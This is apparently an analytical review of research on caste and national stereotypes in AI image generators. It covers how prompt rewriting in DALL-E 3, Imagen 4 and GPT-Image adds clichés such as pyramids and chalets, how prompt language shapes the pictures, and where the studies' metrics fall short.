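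The 14,422 Indian submissions show the variety of failures well but can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because participants were looking for faults and submitted only what they found. The complaints about brides and vendors come from written comments, which accompany 15.0% of the submissions from Karnataka and 21.5% of those from Punjab. A language model grouped the comments before two researchers interpreted them, and it could have missed some themes. The participants were all students, so they were younger and more educated than their neighbours and probably saw more Western media. Some complaints are hard to blame on a generator. One was about child labour in a picture of "an indian kid playing in an construction", where the prompt had put the child on the building site.

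### Western gaze or Indian hierarchy

Ghosh and colleagues interpret their Indian cases through the "Western gaze", the habit, formed under colonial rule, of seeing other countries as poor and backward. They argue that Dalits, Muslims and northeasterners suffer twice, as Indians in Western eyes and as marginalised people within India. *Going PLACES* provides some support for the Western part of this explanation, since the guitar, the burgers and the handshake are what one would expect from systems that had learned much more about the West than about India.

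Singh and colleagues reply that caste is older than colonialism, though British surveys helped turn it into a fixed list of categories. They also warn that blaming only the West lets upper-caste nationalists defend caste as authentic tradition. A generator could depict every garment and temple accurately and still show Brahmins inside the temple and Dalits outside it.

The caste associations in generated images probably came from text and pictures made by people who know caste well, most of them South Asian. Western exoticism explains little of this, because someone who finds all of India exotic has no reason to dress a Vaishya differently from a Shudra, and few people outside South Asia could guess which surnames are stereotypically linked to sweeping. Ghosh's default Indian worker, seated with a laptop, is also hard to explain as a Western fantasy of a backward country. The preference for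 northern Hindus has an obvious Indian precedent in Hindi cinema.

These associations could also come from material that isn't prejudiced. Indian journalists who report deaths in sewers often give the victims' caste to expose an injustice, and a generator could learn to connect Dalits with sewers from their work as easily as from a casteist joke. Neither Ghosh nor Singh and colleagues examined any training data, so "Brahminical" is a better description of the pattern in the pictures than of its source.

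Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, argued at a 2026 conference that Western developers build their models around race and largely fail to recognise caste, according to Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026). This is compatible with both other views, since Indian society could supply the stereotype and an American company that tests for skin tone and gender could then release it without noticing.

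Correcting one bias may also leave another in place. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined stories that GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote about family rituals in four Indian states. Hindus were overrepresented in all four. Asking for diversity somewhat reduced caste bias, but religious bias persisted in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. In Odisha, the same request mostly added tribal rituals. Across the stories, it also brought out themes of music and dance, which risks depicting previously omitted communities through clichés.

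One submission to *Going PLACES* fits neither explanation well. A model showed members of the Bunt community of coastal Karnataka in what the participant called "tribal clothing". *Going PLACES* describes the Bunts as an ethnic group, but they are usually considered a caste, and historically a landowning one. A model that reproduced the local hierarchy would have made them look prosperous. This one seems to have lacked information about them and defaulted to vaguely exotic clothing.

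A generator made in India would offer a more direct test. Ghosh and colleagues recommend tools built for a particular culture, citing as an example Kalaido.ai, which accepts prompts in 17 Indian languages as well as English. They print its pictures of Indian men and women doing everyday things but did not ask it for Brahmin and Dalit professors. In a generator trained on Indian pictures with Indian captions, the contrast between the professors should shrink if it comes mainly from a Western gaze, but should persist, and could well be stronger, if it comes from hierarchies within India.

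## How prompt rewriting and prompt language add stereotypes, 2023 to 2026

The caste audits, like nearly all the earlier ones, examined only finished pictures, so they can't show whether an unrequested temple came from the image model or from prompt revision, the step in many commercial products that rewrites the user's prompt. The language of the prompt may matter too, since the same request can produce different pictures in Hindi and English.

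### Why DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts

OpenAI built prompt rewriting into DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, partly to improve the pictures. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) thought that older generators ignored parts of a prompt because their training captions were poor. One bathtub photograph's caption was little more than the web address of a plumbing shop. The team trained a model to write long, detailed captions, and these made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions. Because a generator trained this way handles short prompts badly, they used GPT-4 to lengthen them. GPT-4 expanded "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a paragraph that added a sunlit field, tattered clothing and a straw hat.

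Betker and colleagues thought GPT-4 would be good at rewriting prompts because it could come up with "plausible details". A straw hat is a harmless guess for a scarecrow, but when a prompt mentions Egypt or India, the most plausible detail may be the one that writers most often associate with the country.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives two more reasons for rewriting prompts: to remove the names of public figures and to make the people in the pictures more varied. In an early trial, the people pictured had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to specify a wider range of people. When researchers prompted DALL-E 3 for "a family" in January 2025, the rewritten prompt described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Google tuned Gemini with the same aim, and the results embarrassed the company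 in 2024.

OpenAI warned that prompt rewriting could "potentially carry inherent biases." Its demographic bias tests checked the gender and race that the rewriting added, so they would have missed stereotyped scenery, such as a pyramid in the background.

Most users never see the new wording, because companies return it to software developers but don't show it on their websites. The guide *Prompt transformation* says that Microsoft's cloud customers can't turn off or customise the rewriting for DALL-E 3. In a forum thread called *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee suggested working around it by beginning the prompt with an instruction not to add any detail. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says that developers can disable the rewriter for Imagen 4, though the pictures may get worse, and that they get the new wording back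 only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

### An audit of the rewritten text

In September 2026, Urman and colleagues published the first large audit of prompt rewriting. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, 20 for each of 14 subjects such as housing, work, politics and holidays. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds helped choose the prompts to avoid assuming an American or western European setting.

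Each of the 280 base prompts had a plain English version, such as "a living room", and 31 versions that named a place in a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This made 8,960 prompts in total. Some places appeared in several languages. India had English and Hindi versions, and Switzerland had German, French and Italian ones. Native speakers checked the translations.

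The researchers ran the prompts on DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They also planned to test a generator from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but xAI stopped returning the rewritten prompts before they could run the test.

Their markedness score shows how far naming a place changes the rewritten text:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewritten plain prompt, rewritten prompt with a place)

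The United States had the lowest average markedness on all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35. So the rewriters' default was closest to American culture, as the image generators' default had been in the early audits. Finland, prompted in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places scored nearly as high.

The design may exaggerate the gap, because the plain prompts were in English and only the prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India had versions that stayed in English. Some rewritten texts also kept foreign words. For example, GPT-Image rewrote "a lawyer in Finland" to describe a "*lakimies*" in "Suomi", which makes the text look more distant without adding a stereotype. English prompts about Finland would show how much of the score comes from the language. Language can't explain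 the whole score, because Germany, prompted in German, had the next lowest markedness after the United Kingdom.

### How the flattening score works

A rewriter could mark Egypt heavily and still describe it well, so Urman and colleagues also measured flattening. They listed the words that each rewriter had added, leaving out place names. A word counts as distinctive of a place if the rewriter adds it often for that place and rarely for others. The score averages two shares:

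prevalence = distinctive words / all the different words added for the place

spread = prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words added / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter adds 500 different words to the prompts about a country, and 100 of them are distinctive. Prevalence is then 0.20. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.90. Flattening is the average of prevalence and spread, which is 0.55 here. GPT-Image also scored 0.55 for Finland when prompted in Swedish.

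Swiss and Nordic places were flattened most. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 on every system, while the United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. The researchers say words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" went into nearly every prompt. The score does not quite establish that, because a prompt counts if it contains any one of the ten words. If each word appeared independently in only a fifth of the prompts, 89% would contain at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

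The choice of average also affects the ranking. The researchers say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that they used the ordinary average to penalise places where the two were unequal. The ordinary average doesn't do this, but the geometric mean, the square root of the product, does. With the geometric mean, the country with 0.20 and 0.90 would score 0.42, while a country with 0.35 and 0.65 would score 0.48, even though its ordinary average is lower (0.50 against 0.55). Switzerland and Finland had low prevalence and very high spread, so their place at the top depends partly on the formula.

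### Pyramids, sombreros and snow

The lists of added words are easier to interpret than the scores. The table shows some of the ten most distinctive for each place.

| Place (prompt language) | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, sphinx, desert, papyrus | pyramid, desert, mosque, pharaonic | pyramid, desert, felucca, koshary |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, tacos | papel picado, mural, tacos, cactus | papel picado, mariachi, sombrero, tacos |
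| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, dune, thobe, abaya | desert, thobe, abaya, Islamic | desert, thobe, ghutra, Islamic |
| India (English) | kurta, saree, chai, temple | kurta, marigold, rangoli, temple | kurta, rickshaw, saree, chai |
| Finland (Finnish) | snow, winter, pine, lake | snow, winter, pine, birch | snow, birch, pine, lake |
| Switzerland (German) | Alps, chalet, snow, fondue | Alps, chalet, snow, village | Alps, chalet, snow, edelweiss |
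| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, baseball | suburban, porch, autumn | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

DALL-E 3's rewriter expanded the prompt "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a description of someone running beside the Nile in light sports clothes, with the pyramids in the background. The clothes suit the activity, but the pyramids associate even a jogger with ancient Egypt. For a prompt about an opposition politician in Australia, the rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

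Some words in the table describe ordinary life. A thobe, a long robe, is ordinary dress for Saudi men, and an Egyptian might well eat koshary, a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, for lunch. A sphinx has much less to do with daily life. The lists also rank the words without giving the number of prompts each one appeared in, so they can't show whether sombreros were added to Mexican party scenes or to government offices.

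At least one word may be an error in the study's own translation. GPT-Image returned about half of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English, and the researchers translated these by machine. "Loincloth" is on its list for Cameroon, where the prompts were in French. The French word *pagne* can mean a loincloth, but in Cameroon it usually means the printed cloth that many people wear every day, so a mistranslation would make ordinary clothing seem primitive.

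### Whether chalets do as much harm as poverty

Urman and colleagues write in their abstract that the rewriters flatten "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts". Being non-Anglophone must account for much of this pattern, because Switzerland and Finland, both rich Western countries, scored higher than China or Egypt. Australia, which is both Western and English-speaking, also had a few distinctive words that appeared almost everywhere. These results suggest that flattening is not limited to non-Western countries. They also don't fit Zhao and Liu's division, which separates the United States and the United Kingdom from other countries, including Germany.

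Prompt rewriters may reduce a place to a stereotype when outsiders mostly describe it in one way. Much of the English text about Switzerland probably comes from the travel industry, while text about Germany covers cars, elections and wars as well as stereotypes such as pretzels. Nobody has tested this, but it would also explain why pyramids appear for Egypt.

However, the score measures narrowness, not harm. A Finnish law firm that wants a picture for its website loses as much control when the rewriter adds snow as an Indian firm does when the rewriter adds marigolds. But snow doesn't suggest that Finns are poor, backward or stuck in the past, while "mud", one of Imagen's distinctive words for Cameroon, could easily suggest all three about Cameroonians. Ugandan raters of Gemini's pictures found the stereotypes of their country demeaning, but Swiss raters did not.

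Few of the other words in the lists refer to poverty. For India, the rewriters added temples, sarees and festival flowers, which are typical of tourism posters rather than pictures of slums. An audit limited to demeaning pictures would miss most of what the rewriters add.

### Running the same prompts with and without rewriting

Depending on the system, between a third and just under half of the most distinctive features in the three systems' pictures were already in the rewritten text. That doesn't prove the text caused them, because an image network might have drawn them anyway. So Urman and colleagues ran an experiment with two image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning (2024) and the newer FLUX.2-dev. They gave each model both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions, keeping all other settings the same. To rule out effects of prompt language, they used only the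 English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers calculated flattening from the words in the descriptions.

| Place | SDXL, original prompts | SDXL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original prompts | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
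| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The averages rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. These figures are not on the same scale as Finland's 0.55. Several of the individual scores exceed 1, which an average of two shares can't do, and an appendix describes the measure as prevalence plus spread. Halving the averages gives a rise from about 0.37 to 0.43 for SDXL and from 0.42 to 0.49 for FLUX.2.

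The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the total rise for SDXL and four-fifths of it for FLUX.2. About 12% of the descriptions of FLUX.2's British pictures mentioned a Union Jack with the original prompts, and 40% did with the rewritten ones. Mentions of rain rose from zero to 9%, and for Australia, mentions of deserts rose from zero to 14%. The experiment gives good evidence that rewriting can add national clichés, but most of it concerns two rich English-speaking countries.

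### India as a partial exception

Rewriting the prompts barely changed India's score because it was already high. With the original prompts, both models' pictures of India differed more from the plain-prompt pictures than their pictures of the other three countries did. Rewriting increased this difference slightly for FLUX.2, and the change for SDXL was small enough to be chance.

Urman and colleagues conclude that the image models supplied some markers of India (bindi, curry and dhoti, a cloth that men wrap around the waist and legs) and the rewriter supplied others (marigold, taj and rangoli, floor patterns in coloured powder). This is roughly right for FLUX.2 but not for SDXL. SDXL's own distinctive words for India were "unpaved", "barefoot", "doorway", "tear" and "badminton". Of the three words credited to the rewriter, only "marigold" also became distinctive in SDXL's pictures, alongside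 "rickshaw" and "cricket".

The division between the two sources is also less certain than it sounds, because it depends on which words made a list of the top 20. A word can drop off the list when others overtake it, even if it appears as often as before. The researchers separately tested whether individual words became more or less frequent, and only three changes for India were clear enough to rule out chance:

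| Model | Word in the descriptions | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| SDXL | doorway | 19.7% | 5.9% |
| SDXL | unpaved | 6.7% | 0.0% |

This table contains none of the six words in the researchers' summary. The pictures probably still had bindis after the prompts were rewritten, with marigolds added to some. The kurta, a long tunic, is everyday clothing for many Indians, so doubling its frequency could even make the pictures more accurate.

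The researchers describe the words that disappeared with SDXL as generic, but unpaved streets are a standard way of depicting India as poor. In this small test, the rewriter seems to have replaced some signs of poverty with decoration. Turning it off to remove the marigolds might bring back the unpaved streets.

### What the experiment can't show

The experiment is useful mainly for showing how much stereotyped imagery appears without prompt rewriting, though it covers only one non-Western country. Rewriting was already expected to affect the pictures, since an image model given a prompt about marigolds will probably draw them.

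The study also used only one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose partly because it was cheap and partly because they could control which model did the rewriting. A larger model might add fewer clichés, or less obvious ones. The study used SDXL and FLUX.2 in place of OpenAI's own image network, which may respond differently to the same text.

Urman and colleagues later added a test on Switzerland, comparing translated prompts, English prompts and rewritten English prompts. Rewriting added words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen". Imagen's rewriter also added lederhosen to some Swiss prompts, so the Bavarian costume that a Swiss rater had marked down in Gemini's pictures may have come from the rewriter. With SDXL, the rewritten prompts gave a median distance of 0.78 from the plain pictures. But Indian prompts in the main experiment gave almost the same distance without rewriting,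 so this figure is weak evidence of how much the rewriter contributed.

A further version of the prompts could use a rewriter that adds just as much detail but has instructions to avoid national symbols. Comparing the versions would show whether longer prompts inevitably bring clichés.

### When the prompt is in Hindi or Chinese

In *SoS*, published in early 2026, University of Hamburg researchers tested whether the language of a prompt could outweigh its meaning. They combined 171 national and cultural identities with "person", "woman" and "man" in three simple sentences, such as "A photo of a German woman". Native speakers translated the 1,539 prompts into 13 other languages. The researchers then ran the prompts on seven open models without prompt rewriters, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to FLUX.1-dev, all now old.

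If language didn't matter, "a German woman" would look much the same in Hindi as in English. The score compares each picture with the average picture of the identity in the prompt and with the average picture for the language of the prompt:

score = cosine similarity (picture, identity average) − cosine similarity (picture, language average)

If a Hindi prompt for a German woman produces a picture with a similarity of 0.60 to the average German picture and 0.70 to the average picture from Hindi prompts, the score is −0.10, which means the language influenced the picture more than the word "German" did. Six of the seven models had a negative average score. The exception was AltDiffusion, which its developers had trained on nine languages.

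The paper reports that prompt language strongly led those six models in at least two languages each. "Strongly" here means in the lowest quarter of all the combinations of model and language, so a combination could qualify even if the effect were tiny. The content of the pictures is better evidence. FLUX.1-dev's pictures from Chinese prompts contained 61.9% of the visual stereotypes of Chinese people on an existing list, although nearly all of the prompts asked for people of other nationalities. Finnish prompts tended to produce snowy forests, and one model drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures of people.

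The earlier figure for sarees in pictures from Hindi prompts (more than 16% of the descriptions) is for AltDiffusion, which was the model least affected by language overall but had no training in Hindi. Only a handful of the 171 identities are South Asian, so almost all of those sarees were on people whose identity in the prompt was not South Asian. If about half of the pictures showed women, roughly one woman in three wore a saree.

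A likely reason is that the models couldn't process Hindi. A text encoder with little training in a language may detect the script without capturing the sentence's meaning, so the image network receives something close to "Indian" and nothing about Germans. Other results fit this explanation. When Kandinsky 3 received prompts in several languages it had not learned, descriptions of its pictures often mentioned butterflies or called the pictures dreamlike, and neither is a national stereotype. "Blood" appeared in nearly a quarter of the descriptions of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts.

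### The opposite complaint

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, object that the language of a prompt has too little effect. They say a request for "a traditional building" in Turkish or Portuguese produces something neutral or vaguely English. They tested the multilingual models AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion by having two vision-language models guess which of 15 language regions each picture came from. When the prompts named the culture, as in "Chinese clothes", the guesses were right for 44% of AltDiffusion's pictures and 36% of PEA-Diffusion's. With the noun alone, the scores were much lower. The models could evidently draw the cultures but did not do so unless the prompt named them.

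The two studies agree about AltDiffusion more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a model trained on many languages depends less on the language of the prompt, but they disagree about what such a model should do. The Hamburg researchers offer a sensible compromise, in which the prompt's language could guide a picture of the president's house but should not affect one of a medieval knight. A Hindi speaker who asks for "a wedding" probably wants an Indian one, but doesn't want a saree when asking for "a German woman".

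Shi and colleagues traced the cultural signal to a few units in one layer of the text encoder. Switching those units off in PEA-Diffusion cut a model's correct guesses of the pictures' culture from 36% to 8%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left them at 33%. The researchers propose amplifying these units, or training only that layer, so that a Turkish prompt produces a Turkish building. They told their annotators to reject stereotypes, but pictures score higher on their test if a model can identify them as Turkish, and the most clichéd pictures may be the easiest to identify. Turning the same units down might reduce clichés, but would probably remove correct details too.

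### Newer products and prompt language

Commercial products may have reduced the problem by translating prompts into English, since an image model that never receives Hindi can't react to its script. UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, an early test of the generator in ChatGPT, found that every prompt was translated into English, whatever its original language. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 still returned only English text.

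Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, tested six recent systems, including Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2-dev, with their rewriters where they had them. They looked at the values a picture suggests instead of dress or objects. For example, a teacher who sits among the pupils suggests equality, while one who lectures from the front suggests hierarchy. For each pair of opposing values, A and B, the score is

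score = (pictures showing only A − pictures showing only B) / (pictures showing A, B or both)

Scores run from −1 to 1. Switching from English to Chinese or Hindi typically changed a score by 0.07, and switching to Thai changed it by 0.08. Naming a country had a larger effect. When English prompts set the scene in China instead of the United States, the score for hierarchy rose by an average of 0.31 and that for individualism fell by 0.22. In one picture, a guest bowed slightly and offered a gift with both hands to an older host in a Zhongshan suit, a style associated with twentieth-century China.

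These results don't contradict the Hamburg ones, because the clothing in a picture can change to sarees while the picture's values stay the same. They also don't show that the language problem is over, since Lyu and colleagues left the open models out of the Hindi and Thai tests for performing poorly in those languages. An easy way to check whether translation has solved the problem would be to ask a current product for "a German woman" in Hindi and count the sarees in its pictures.

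### Remedies for each source

The rewriter is the easiest part of the system to change. OpenAI altered the people in DALL-E 3's pictures by tuning ChatGPT's instructions, without needing new photographs. A developer could instruct the rewriter to add a national symbol only when the prompt calls for one, then run the 280 prompts again to check whether fewer pyramids appear. Showing users the rewritten prompt before generating the picture would also help, since someone who sees "marigold garlands" in a prompt about an office could delete the phrase. Turning the rewriter off would bring back the problems with short prompts.

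Rewording the prompt will not remove a bindi that the image network adds by itself. Removing it requires different training pictures or captions, or further training of the kind SCoFT uses.

Adding better photographs of India to the training data would do little to correct the German woman in a saree if the model can't process the language of the prompt. The model needs to be trained in Hindi, or the prompt needs to be translated first. Translation can also introduce errors, because English may lack a word for what the user meant. If *pagne* is translated as "loincloth", the image model will draw a loincloth.
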